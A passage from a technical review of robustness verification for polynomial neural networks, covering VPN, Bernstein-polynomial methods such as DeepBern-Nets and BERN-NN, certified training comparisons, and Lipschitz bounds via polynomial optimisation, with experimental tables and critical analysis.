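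Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that can find the global minimum of a quadratic function, even a non-convex one. They trained degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and verified the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in each test set. They gave VPN 60 seconds for each combination of image and rival class and let Gurobi run until it converged.

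| Data | ε | VPN: time, robust, not robust, timed out | Gurobi: time, robust, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00725 | 1.76 s, 924, 37, 0 | 16.6 s, 924, 37 |
| MNIST | 0.013 | 1.78 s, 890, 71, 0 | 15.13 s, 890, 71 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.43 s, 267, 682, 12 | 6.25 s, 270, 691 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 1.5 s, 155, 790, 16 | 4.47 s, 162, 799 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/610 | 1.03 s, 370, 90, 0 | 328 s, 370, 90 |
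| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 1.0 s, 277, 183, 0 | 250.07 s, 277, 183 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.92 s, 28, 427, 5 | 87.93 s, 31, 429 |
| STL-10 | 1/610 | 5.06 s, 220, 142, 0 | out of memory |
| STL-10 | 1/255 | 3.61 s, 113, 246, 3 | out of memory |
| STL-10 | 4/255 | 1.39 s, 1, 360, 1 | out of memory |

VPN was about 9 times as fast as Gurobi at the smallest ε on MNIST and more than 300 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference arises because Gurobi receives the expanded quadratic form, which has d² coefficients, whereas VPN works with the factors. The expanded form did not fit into memory for STL-10.

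In the four settings where both programs ran and VPN had no time-outs, VPN and Gurobi found the same number of robust images. At larger ε, VPN left 33 images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 undecided, and Gurobi decided all of them. The counts imply that 13 were robust and 20 were not. Gradient descent had missed the counterexamples for those 20, so some images that survive an attack are not robust.

This experiment is a best case for VPN. The Hessian of a degree-2 network is constant, so the interval Hessian is exact. The networks also classify photographs poorly, with 460 of 1,000 images correct on CIFAR-10 and 362 on STL-10. The smallest ε is less than half a brightness step.

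### Tighter bounds than intervals and zonotopes

A second experiment used convolutional polynomial networks, which apply the same small weight pattern at every position in the image. VPN rewrites each convolution as an ordinary linear layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared lower bounds from intervals, α-convexification with a single α, and DeepT-Fast, which Bonaert and colleagues developed in 2021 to verify transformers.

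DeepT-Fast uses zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share variables. Linear operations are exact, so t − t is 0. Multiplying two quantities creates quadratic terms, whose range the method covers with a new, independent variable. The method loses information only at multiplications, but these are the only nonlinear operations in a product-form network.

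The next table gives the results with a time limit of 120 seconds. The upper limit is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which no counterexample turned up.

| Network | ε | DeepT-Fast, verified | VPN, verified | Upper limit | VPN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.015 | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 50 s |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 69 s |
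| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 1/255 | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 89 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 275 s |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 224 s |
| STL-10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 2,481 s |

Interval bounds verified 0% in every row. DeepT-Fast was much faster than VPN, taking between 0.5 and 4 seconds on the two smaller data sets and 26 seconds on STL-10, but it verified a far smaller percentage at the larger values of ε. The STL-10 results cover only the first 360 images because VPN took about 41 minutes per image. VPN checks the time limit only at the end of an iteration, so it can run well past the limit.

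On CIFAR-10, the gap between verified accuracy and its upper limit grows with both ε and the degree. At degree 2, it rises from 0.2 percentage points at ε = 1/255 to 2.1 at ε = 2/255. At degree 4, it rises from 1.2 to 14. The degree-2 and degree-4 networks also differ in convolution size and number of channels, so the higher degree may not fully explain the larger gap.

In a separate test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied the degree from 2 to 7 in fully connected networks with 25 hidden units on MNIST. For each image, they measured the distance between the first lower bound and the upper bound from gradient descent. At small ε, α-convexification was clearly tighter than intervals and DeepT-Fast for every degree. Interval bounds were tighter only when both the degree and ε were large.

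This pattern fits the formula for the gap. Interval bounds add up the first-order effects of the hidden units instead of letting them cancel, so their error shrinks only in proportion to ε. The convexification gap shrinks in proportion to ε², so convexification does better than intervals in small boxes and worse in large ones. The large boxes matter little for robustness, since at ε of about 0.1 gradient descent easily finds counterexamples, leaving almost nothing to verify.

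### Failure at high degree

A comparison with β-CROWN, the verifier that adds split conditions to backward linear bounds, provides the clearest evidence of VPN's limits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained polynomial networks on MNIST to match four standard ReLU benchmarks, giving each network a degree equal to the number of ReLU layers and about the same number of weights. They took the β-CROWN results from the paper that introduced that verifier and used the same values of ε.

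| ReLU network | β-CROWN, verified | Upper limit | Polynomial network | VPN, verified | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 69.9% | 84.2% | degree 5, 30 units | 24.7% | 81.1% |
| 6 layers of 200 | 77.4% | 90.1% | degree 5, 81 units | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| 9 layers of 100 | 62.0% | 82.0% | degree 8, 24 units | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| 9 layers of 200 | 73.5% | 91.1% | degree 8, 70 units | 0.6% | 91.6% |

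The polynomial networks seem about as hard to attack as the ReLU networks, since the upper limits are similar. At degree 5 and ε = 0.015, VPN proves a larger share of images robust than β-CROWN does on the corresponding ReLU network, but at degree 8 it proves almost no images robust. In the last row, gradient descent finds no counterexample for 91.6% of the images, but VPN proves only 0.6% robust.

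The results differ on the convolutional benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, VPN verified 15.7% of images for a degree-2 network, with an upper limit of 16.1%, while β-CROWN verified 46.3% for the smaller ReLU network, with a limit of 48.1%. VPN left few images undecided, and its verified accuracy is low because the network is easy to attack. A separately trained network of the same polynomial design reached 25.4% in the comparison with DeepT-Fast, so results for a single trained network are weak evidence about the whole class.

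Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the failure at high degree to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer. The product form makes it possible to see how. By the product rule, the Hessian of a product of N linear factors has one term for every ordered pair of factors, and each term contains the product of the other N − 2 factors. The number of terms and the length of these products both grow with the degree:

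| Degree | Terms in the Hessian | Remaining factors per term | Range of their product if each lies between 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | exactly 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 8 | 56 | 6 | 0.016 to 11.4 |

The factors all depend on the same pixels, so the dependency problem returns, now in the second derivatives instead of the output. Wide ranges lower the diagonal of L_H, which raises α and widens the gap. Splitting does not lower α, because VPN keeps the value from the original box. Recomputing α for each smaller box would give tighter bounds at high degree, but would require another run of the power method each time.

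Abad Rocamora and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that low-degree networks can perform comparably. In their own experiments, a degree-4 network classifies 98.6% of handwritten digits correctly, which supports this claim. The support is weaker for photographs, where the best accuracy in these experiments is 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on STL-10. They acknowledge that VPN is far from being able to verify the deep polynomial networks that perform best.

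### The effect of image size

The number of inputs matters as well as the degree. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three networks of degree 4 with 25 hidden units on STL-10, one on the original images and two on reduced copies.

| Image size | Inputs | Accuracy | Verified / upper limit at 1/255 | Verified / upper limit at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 35.1% | 4.8% / 10.6% | 0.0% / 2.4% |
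| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 35.6% | 11.7% / 12.6% | 0.6% / 3.2% |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 31.8% | 17.9% / 18.0% | 7.2% / 8.9% |

Shrinking the images made the networks harder to attack. The paper suggests this is because smaller inputs lead to more robust features. It also made robustness easier to prove. At 1/255, VPN verified fewer than half of the images that the attacks had not broken at full size, and nearly all of them at 32 × 32. If α stays the same, the gap formula predicts this kind of improvement, because the limit α·d·ε² is proportional to the number of inputs, d.

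### Extensions and later work

The search requires only a twice-differentiable margin and a valid α. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the Hessian calculation to a nested product form, in which each layer mixes the hidden units before multiplying. For one such degree-2 network, VPN verified 76.2% of the images at ε = 0.026, with an upper limit of 76.4%. They also derived a bound on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue for networks that feed one polynomial into another. The bound combines the curvature of both polynomials with the slope of the first, so errors in all three add to α.

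Later methods avoid the interval Hessian. GenBaB bounds each product separately and splits the ranges of the quantities inside the network, and verifiers for Bernstein activations get their bounds from the polynomial's coefficients. Alexandr and colleagues (2026) set up a system of polynomial equations for each rival class, without any splitting. The system's real solutions include the point nearest to the image among those where the two classes have equal scores, and they compare that point's distance from the image with ε.

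## Bernstein polynomials: activations chosen so that bounds are cheap

VPN and GenBaB have to bound whatever polynomials a trained network contains. A designer can instead choose activations before training whose range is easy to compute. Bernstein polynomials are suitable because their coefficients directly bound their values.

### The Bernstein form

On an interval from l to u, one can write any polynomial p of degree at most n as

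p(t) = c₀B₀(t) + c₁B₁(t) + … + cₙBₙ(t),

where Bₖ(t) = C(n, k) · (t − l)^k · (u − t)^(n−k) / (u − l)^n and C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. The numbers c₀ to cₙ are the Bernstein coefficients of p on this interval.

On the interval, the Bₖ(t) are nonnegative and, by the binomial theorem, add up to 1. So p(t) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. At the ends of the interval, p(l) = c₀ and p(u) = cₙ.

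For t² with t between −2 and 2, the Bernstein coefficients are 4, −4 and 4, which gives the range [−4, 4]. The upper limit is exact, but the lower limit is too low because a square is never negative.

A simple recursion gives the coefficients on a smaller interval. To cut the interval at a point that lies a fraction τ of the way from l to u, replace each pair of neighbouring coefficients a, b by (1 − τ)a + τb, and repeat until one number is left. Cutting t² in the middle, at 0, gives three rows:

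- 4, −4, 4
- 0, 0
- 0

The first entries of the rows, 4, 0, 0, are the coefficients between −2 and 0. The last entries, read from the bottom up, are 0, 0, 4, the coefficients between 0 and 2. On each half, the smallest and largest coefficients now give the exact range, [0, 4]. Cutting twice gives the coefficients on any subinterval and takes about n² operations. Between 1 and 1.5, for example, t² has the coefficients 1, 1.5 and 2.25, which again give the exact range.

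### One layer at a time or the whole margin

In the two-input example, bounding the square network one layer at a time with the Bernstein form still gives a lower bound of −3 on the margin. This is no better than plain intervals, because their upper limit of 4 for each square was already exact.

The verifier can do better by writing the whole margin, 5 − 2x1² − 2x2², in Bernstein form over the input box. Between −1 and 1, the coefficients of x² are 1, −1 and 1. With two inputs, there is one coefficient of the margin for each pair:

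| | 1 | −1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **−1** | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| **1** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The smallest coefficient, 1, is the true minimum because it belongs to a corner of the box, where the coefficient equals the value of the polynomial. The largest coefficient is 9, well above the true maximum of 5.

A polynomial with degree n in each of d inputs has (n + 1)^d coefficients, so the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The example has 9, but a polynomial with degree 2 in each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit has 3^784, a 375-digit number, which is too many to compute. Image classifiers therefore need the layer-by-layer method, while the whole-network form can be used for controllers with a few inputs.

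### DeepBern-Nets and Bern-IBP

*DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2024) presents networks designed for the layer-by-layer method. Each neuron's activation is a polynomial in Bernstein form. The designer chooses its degree, and training adjusts its coefficients along with the network's weights.

The Bernstein form depends on an interval, so every neuron needs one that contains all the values it can receive. Each training step first computes these intervals, starting from the full range of the inputs, for instance 0 to 1 for every pixel. It uses interval arithmetic in the linear layers and takes the smallest and largest coefficients as the bounds on each activation's output. The network stores the intervals and uses them to evaluate its activations. This adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time, depending on the degree and the size of the network.

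High powers usually make training unstable because their slopes grow very large for large inputs. Khedr and Shoukry limit the slope of a degree-n Bernstein activation on the interval [l, u] to 2n times the largest absolute coefficient, regardless of the input. Their limit omits a division by u − l, so it is guaranteed only for intervals of length 1 or more.

To verify an image, Bern-IBP starts from the small box around it and passes intervals through the network, bounding all the class scores in one pass. At each activation, it uses the recursion to convert the coefficients from the stored interval to the narrower one that the box produces, then takes the smallest and largest new coefficients as bounds.

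Ordinary interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds on the same activation because t appears many times in the formula. If t² is written in Bernstein form on [−2, 2] and t lies between 1 and 1.5, bounding the three terms separately and adding the results gives [0.5625, 2.5625] instead of [1, 2.25]. Bern-IBP removes this dependency problem inside each activation but not between neurons, where it caused the bound of −3 in the example.

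The stored intervals also limit how fast the errors between neurons can grow. Suppose the values entering a layer's neurons cover at most a fraction δ of their stored intervals. By the recursion, the new coefficients span at most nδ times the range of the old ones, so the fraction in the next layer is at most nδ. For pixels between 0 and 1, the fraction starts at 2ε and is at most 2ε·n^s after s layers of activations. With ε = 0.01, degree n = 2 and s = 3 layers, the bound is 16%.

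ReLU has no such limit. If a neuron's inputs range from −10 to 0.1, those between 0 and 0.1 cover about 1% of that range but produce every output the neuron can have. Still, a limit relative to the stored range does not guarantee a proof, because the margin may be small compared with that range.

### Networks trained against attacks

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which means searching at each training step for harmful changes to the images and training on the altered images. The resulting networks resist attacks but are hard to verify. Khedr and Shoukry trained convolutional DeepBern-Nets this way, using 100-step projected gradient descent as the attack, and compared Bern-IBP with an interval method that ignores the Bernstein structure.

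| Data | Degree, parameters | ε | Intervals, verified | Bern-IBP, verified | Upper limit from attacks | Bern-IBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4, 190,426 | 0.01 | 0% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 1.4 s |
| MNIST | 4, 190,426 | 0.03 | 0% | 72.1% | 92.5% | 1.4 s |
| MNIST | 4, 190,426 | 0.1 | 0% | 65.2% | 75.3% | 1.4 s |
| MNIST | 2, 905,882 | 0.01 | 0% | 80.2% | 95.4% | 2.1 s |
| MNIST | 2, 905,882 | 0.03 | 0% | 56.5% | 90.6% | 2.1 s |
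| MNIST | 2, 905,882 | 0.1 | 0% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6, 258,626 | 1/255 | 0% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 1.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6, 258,626 | 2/255 | 0% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 1.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4, 1,235,994 | 1/255 | 0% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 4.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4, 1,235,994 | 2/255 | 0% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 4.3 s |

For degree-2 networks on MNIST, verified accuracy rises from 56.5% to 72.4% as ε grows from 0.03 to 0.1. A single network's verified accuracy cannot rise with ε, because Bern-IBP's bounds never get looser on a smaller box, so any image verified at a larger ε is also verified at a smaller one. The results for different ε must therefore come from separately trained networks, and they don't measure how one network's verified accuracy falls as ε increases.

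Khedr and Shoukry did not train ReLU networks in the same way for this experiment, relying instead on earlier findings that verifiers usually fail on ReLU networks trained against attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) later reported similar failures in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks against attacks and ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images in each of five settings. It verified none of them within the 1,000-second limit.

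However, the ReLU networks were much better classifiers. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the network of Melis and colleagues classified 88.7% of the unaltered images correctly, and 72.4% withstood a strong set of attacks. The two DeepBern-Nets classified 46.8% and 54.7% correctly. Some of the difference in verifiability may therefore arise because the polynomial networks compute simpler functions. On handwritten digits the accuracies are closer, at 97% and 99%, so the difference in verifiability there is better evidence of the activations' effect.

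Verification also succeeds more often on smaller ReLU networks than these failures suggest. In the comparison with VPN, β-CROWN verified between 62% and 77% of the images for the fully connected benchmarks.

### Certified training

One can also train a network to be verifiable. In certified training, the loss includes a bound on the worst case over the whole input region, so training improves the bound as well as the accuracy. Khedr and Shoukry computed this bound with Bern-IBP and compared their results with published figures for ReLU networks from a 2020 benchmark by Li, Xie and Li. Each cell gives the verified accuracy in percent, first for the DeepBern-Net and then for the ReLU network.

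| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| Fully connected B | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| Fully connected C | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| Convolutional A | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
| Convolutional B | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
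| Convolutional C | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

The DeepBern-Nets are ahead in 13 of the 24 cells, the ReLU networks in 8, and 3 are ties. The split between architectures matters more than the total. Among the fully connected networks, the polynomial version is ahead in 11 cells and tied in 1. Among the convolutional networks, it is ahead in 2, tied in 2 and behind in 8, by as much as 15 points. For all four combinations of data set and ε, the best result comes from a convolutional network, and the best ReLU figure is at least as high as the best polynomial figure.

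Khedr and Shoukry followed the benchmark's rules, training for a fixed number of epochs without gradually increasing ε, so the training budgets roughly match. Parameter counts are similar but not equal. The polynomial networks also have a degree to tune, which may help them. The bounding methods favour ReLU, because the table uses the best result the benchmark reports for each ReLU network but only the Bern-IBP result for each polynomial network. Differences of one or two points therefore mean little. The comparison also omits accuracy on unaltered images, which certified training often reduces.

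### The best certified training of ReLU networks

Certified training of ReLU networks has improved since that benchmark. De Palma (2026) describes the main change in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Early methods trained only on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, which made networks easy to verify but less accurate. Current methods combine that bound with the loss on attacked images, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and use branch and bound after training for the harder proofs.

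The newest methods add a teacher, which is a network trained against attacks. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's class probabilities. The table below compares verified accuracies in percent. The two rows from the 2020 comparison show its best result in each column, and the last three rows come from Melis and colleagues.

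| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBern-Nets, best | 95 | 82 | 49 | 37 |
| ReLU, best in the 2020 benchmark | 95 | 88 | 51 | 38 |
| ReLU, trained on interval bounds only | 98.3 | 93.8 | 56.0 | 35.3 |
| ReLU, trained with a teacher's probabilities | 98.5 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 35.8 |
| SortNet, not a ReLU network | 98.1 | 93.4 | 56.9 | 40.4 |

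The current ReLU networks lead the polynomial ones by 12 points on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 and by 16 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Even training on interval bounds alone does better than the polynomial networks in three of the four columns. At 2/255, the ReLU network of Melis and colleagues also classifies 79.2% of the unaltered images correctly. De Palma's method classifies 81.6% of them correctly and has a verified accuracy of 64.6%.

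At 8/255, the DeepBern-Net's 37% is higher than the best current ReLU figure of 35.8%, but so is the 2020 benchmark's ReLU figure of 38%. ReLU training is unlikely to have become worse since then, so the 2020 and current ReLU figures were probably measured differently. SortNet, whose design prevents its outputs from changing by more than its inputs do, has the highest figure in this column.

The computing resources also differ widely. Khedr and Shoukry used a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and one interval pass per image. Complete verification of current ReLU networks can take many minutes per image on much stronger hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, used a cluster with four H100 GPUs per node. It also augmented the CIFAR-10 training data with random flips and crops, as is standard in this field.

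Khedr and Shoukry did not claim record results, which they say usually require very long training with carefully planned schedules. How DeepBern-Nets would perform with current training methods and branch and bound is therefore unknown. Tighter bounds alone may not close the gap to record results. For ReLU networks, De Palma reports that the loosest relaxations gave the best results as training losses, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

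### Reachable sets of a quadrotor controller

A third experiment compares the two activations under more equal conditions. Khedr and Shoukry trained networks to control a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and linear dynamics. The ReLU and Bernstein versions had the same architecture, training data and training procedure.

The task was to bound the reachable set, which contains every state the quadrotor can be in after a given number of steps. Errors can accumulate because each step starts from the bound computed for the previous one. Khedr and Shoukry computed bounds over six steps, using CROWN and α-CROWN for the ReLU controller and Bern-IBP for the Bernstein controller. They compared the volume of each computed set with a reference volume estimated from many simulated states.

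The Bernstein controller's sets were much closer to their reference volume. This is evidence for the activation and bounding method together more than for the activation alone, since Bern-IBP cannot run on a ReLU network. The two controllers also behave slightly differently, and the comparison covers only one system, which has few inputs, and does not include branch and bound. Later work has kept to this kind of application. *RampoNN* (2025) uses DeepBern-Nets for reachability analysis to search for security flaws in control systems.

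### Linear bounds and splitting for Bernstein activations

Bern-IBP still loses the dependencies between neurons. CROWN's backward pass keeps some of them, and it needs only a line above and a line below each activation. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) derives both lines from the Bernstein coefficients. It pairs the n + 1 coefficients with equally spaced points from l to u and, for any chosen slope m, subtracts m times each point's position from its coefficient. The smallest and largest results are the intercepts of two lines with slope m that enclose the activation between l and u.

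For t² on [−2, 2], the slope between the endpoints is 0, so the lower and upper lines are the constants −4 and 4. Computing the Bernstein coefficients separately on [−2, 0] and [0, 2] raises the lower line to 0. Halving a short interval divides the distance between the lines by about four, as it does with GenBaB's lines for squares.

Albool and Shoukry use these lines to solve the reverse problem of finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Their method splits inputs or neurons, whichever should reduce the error more. A sum of many pixel values rarely comes near its extremes, so the method splits a neuron's interval into a narrow central part, which holds almost all the inputs, and two tails, rather than cutting it in half.

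The experiments used image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The task was to find the part of a small input box where the margin exceeds its median. The method proved between 2% and 85% of this set on average, depending on the network, and no run took more than 176 seconds. A baseline that combined CROWN with input splitting proved nothing in any of the 108 runs, but this was a weak comparison because splitting single pixels achieves little in an image with hundreds or thousands of them.

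The new method also worked less well on wider networks. For networks with certified training, increasing the width from 100 to 500 neurons per layer reduced the proved part from 16–70% to 2–14%. For networks whose activation slopes were limited to between 0.025 and 0.4, it fell only from 43–65% to 37–48%. The experiments include no ReLU networks, so they do not show whether polynomial or ReLU networks are easier to verify.

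### Bounding ReLU networks with polynomials

Bernstein polynomials can also help verify ordinary ReLU networks. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) bounds each undecided ReLU neuron with one polynomial above and one below, where linear methods use straight lines. The upper polynomial takes the values of ReLU at equally spaced points as its Bernstein coefficients. It lies above ReLU because ReLU is convex. At degree 1 it is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The lower polynomial is the same curve, shifted down until it passes through zero at ReLU's bend.

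BERN-NN substitutes these polynomials into each other layer by layer, so each neuron's bounds are polynomials in the network's inputs. This preserves the dependencies between neurons that Bern-IBP loses.

The ReLU network in the two-input example shows the benefit. Its margin is 3 − max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), and between −2 and 2 the degree-2 polynomial above max(0, h) is (h + 2)²/8. Substituting h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 gives

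margin ≥ 2 − x1 − (x1² + x2²)/4.

The smallest Bernstein coefficient of this bound over the box is 0.5, which proves robustness without splitting, whereas intervals gave a lower bound of −1 and the triangle relaxation gave 0. The true minimum is 1.

Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues compare the areas of the enclosures for a neuron with inputs between −6 and 10, and report 80 for linear methods, 37.5 for degree 2, 28.1 for degree 3 and 16.9 for degree 8. The figure of 80 overstates the looseness of linear methods because it uses zero as the lower line. With y = s as the lower line, which CROWN can also use, the area is 48, and the full triangle has an area of 30. The degree-2 enclosure is therefore tighter than two lines but looser than the triangle.

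In *BERN-NN-IBF*, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues improve the lower polynomial by choosing the best of three candidates: zero, s, and s(s − l)/(u − l). In the same example, the third candidate reduces the total area for degree 2 from 37.5 to 26.7, slightly less than the triangle's area. The upper polynomial is not optimal, although they call it that. The parabola (s + 5)²/20 also lies above ReLU everywhere, and the area between it and ReLU is 6.3, compared with 14 for the upper polynomial.

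### Measured tightness and speed

Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues compared four methods on six small neural controllers with two to four inputs. Most of the controllers have two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the largest, controller 5, has two layers of 100. The table gives the width of the output bounds divided by the volume of the input box, where smaller is better, followed by the time in seconds.

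| Controller | Symbolic intervals | α-CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55, 0.01 s | 3.64, 2.4 s | 1.44, 0.6 s | 1.72, 0.2 s |
| 2 | 9.79, 0.01 s | 8.57, 2.9 s | 9.63, 0.8 s | 9.00, 0.5 s |
| 3 | 1.03, 0.01 s | 0.74, 2.9 s | 1.11, 0.8 s | 0.84, 0.4 s |
| 4 | 8.55, 0.01 s | 15.87, 2.7 s | 8.92, 0.9 s | 7.16, 0.3 s |
| 5 | 53.39, 0.01 s | 77.73, 2.9 s | 54.81, 18.4 s | 42.75, 7.7 s |
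| 6 | 2.80, 0.01 s | 3.26, 3.1 s | 3.45, 1.3 s | 2.14, 0.5 s |

In Fatnassi and colleagues' table, BERN-NN-IBF gives the tightest bounds only for controllers 4, 5 and 6, although they write that it was invariably the most accurate. The older BERN-NN is tighter for controller 1, and α-CROWN is tighter for controllers 2 and 3. BERN-NN-IBF is tighter than α-CROWN in four of the six cases, by 34% to 55%, and is faster on every controller except the largest.

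They also tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. It was faster than CROWN and gave tighter bounds for all ten properties. Both comparisons measure a single bound without branch and bound, so they do not show which method would complete a proof sooner.

The approach does not extend to images. In BERN-NN, each layer multiplies the degree of the bounds by the degree of the ReLU approximation. After four layers with degree-2 approximations, a bound can have degree 16 in each input, and with six inputs it has 17^6, or about 24 million, coefficients. BERN-NN can reduce the bounds to linear functions every few layers, but the results are then looser.

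BERN-NN-IBF saves memory by storing each term of a polynomial as a product of one-variable polynomials. For ten inputs and degree 3, a term takes 40 numbers, while the full table of coefficients has about a million entries. On a GPU limited to 10 gigabytes, BERN-NN ran out of memory at 6 inputs, while BERN-NN-IBF could handle up to 25. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were 8 inputs for BERN-NN and 47 for BERN-NN-IBF.

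The method takes computing time as well as memory, because finding the smallest coefficient generally means computing all of them, although a GPU can compute many at once. With 47 inputs, even degree 2 gives more than 10²² coefficients, so that test presumably used a shortcut for positive inputs, which Fatnassi and colleagues describe as evaluating just two coefficients. The first and last would not be enough in general. For example, x − x² reaches ¼ between 0 and 1, but its coefficients on that interval are 0, ½ and 0.

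## Lipschitz constants and output bounds by polynomial optimization

BERN-NN uses polynomials to verify networks that are not polynomial themselves. Polynomial optimisation, which minimises or maximises a polynomial subject to polynomial equations and inequalities, applies to both ReLU networks and networks with polynomial activations. A verifier can use it to bound how fast the margin changes or to bound the margin directly.

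### From a constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant L of the margin is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the margin at an image z₀ is g(z₀), then at any other input z

g(z) ≥ g(z₀) − L · ‖z − z₀‖.

The margin therefore stays positive at every distance below g(z₀)/L. A local constant, which holds only over a limited region, certifies the same radius if the region contains every input within that radius.

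L depends on how one measures distance. For a box, the distance is the largest change to any single input, and L is the maximum sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For a Euclidean ball, L is the maximum length of the gradient.

In the ReLU network of the two-input example, the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) or (0, 0), so L is 2 for boxes. The margin at the centre is 3, which certifies a radius of 3/2. This is the largest possible radius, because the margin falls to zero at x1 = 3/2, x2 = 0.

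Larger networks have too many linear pieces to list. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that mixed-integer programming can find exact local constants, but only for small ReLU networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes less computation. In the example, changing both inputs by δ can change h1 by 2δ, so the first layer has the constant 2. The output layer's constant is also 2, and ReLU's is 1. The product is 4, which certifies a radius of only 3/4. The product is too large because no single change to the inputs moves both h1 and h2 by the full 2δ, and such errors multiply in deep networks.

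### The gradient as a polynomial

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, introduced a tighter method called LiPopt. It starts from the chain rule. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_d and a single output, the gradient is

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … D_(d−1) W_dᵀ,

where the diagonal matrix Dᵢ contains the slopes of the activations in layer i at the input x.

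These slopes depend on x in a complicated way, so LiPopt replaces each of them with an independent variable s between 0 and 1. This is valid for every activation whose slope stays in that range, including ELU and softplus, two smooth relatives of ReLU. To turn the sum of absolute values into a polynomial, LiPopt adds one variable t between −1 and 1 for each input. The sum of the absolute entries of a vector v is the largest value of tᵀv. The constant L is therefore at most the maximum of

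p(t, s) = tᵀ W₁ᵀ S₁ W₂ᵀ S₂ … S_(d−1) W_dᵀ,

where Sᵢ is Dᵢ with its slopes replaced by variables. Latorre and colleagues call p the norm-gradient polynomial. It has one term for every path through the network from an input to the output. Each term multiplies the weights along the path by one t and one s per hidden layer, so the degree of p is d.

In this work, the polynomial appears only in the verifier, not in the networks themselves. Its variables are slopes and signs rather than pixels.

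The theorem behind LiPopt requires a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. But the slope of a ReLU neuron is 0 or 1 on every linear piece, so the same polynomial also gives a valid bound for ReLU networks. In the two-input example it is

p = −s1(t1 + t2) − s2(t1 − t2).

Its maximum is 2, the true constant.

The bound is not always exact because it treats the neurons' slopes as independent, which they are not. In the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), the first neuron is on for positive x and the second for x below −1. They are never on together, so the function's slope is always 0 or 1, but the norm-gradient polynomial, t(s1 + s2), reaches 2.

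### Krivine's certificate

Finding the maximum of p exactly is NP-hard in general, so LiPopt looks for an upper bound λ and a proof that λ − p is never negative. The proof uses Krivine's 1964 theorem. If the variables are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and λ − p is strictly positive for all such values, then λ − p is a sum of products of the factors xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ, each with a positive coefficient. These products are never negative on that range, so anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the sum and comparing it with λ − p.

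For the polynomial above, with λ = 2, such a sum is

2 − p = s1(1 + t1) + (1 − s1)(1 − t2) + s2(1 + t1) + (1 − s2)(1 + t2).

For a variable t between −1 and 1, the factors 1 + t and 1 − t are the rescaled versions of x and 1 − x. All four products are nonnegative, so p never exceeds 2.

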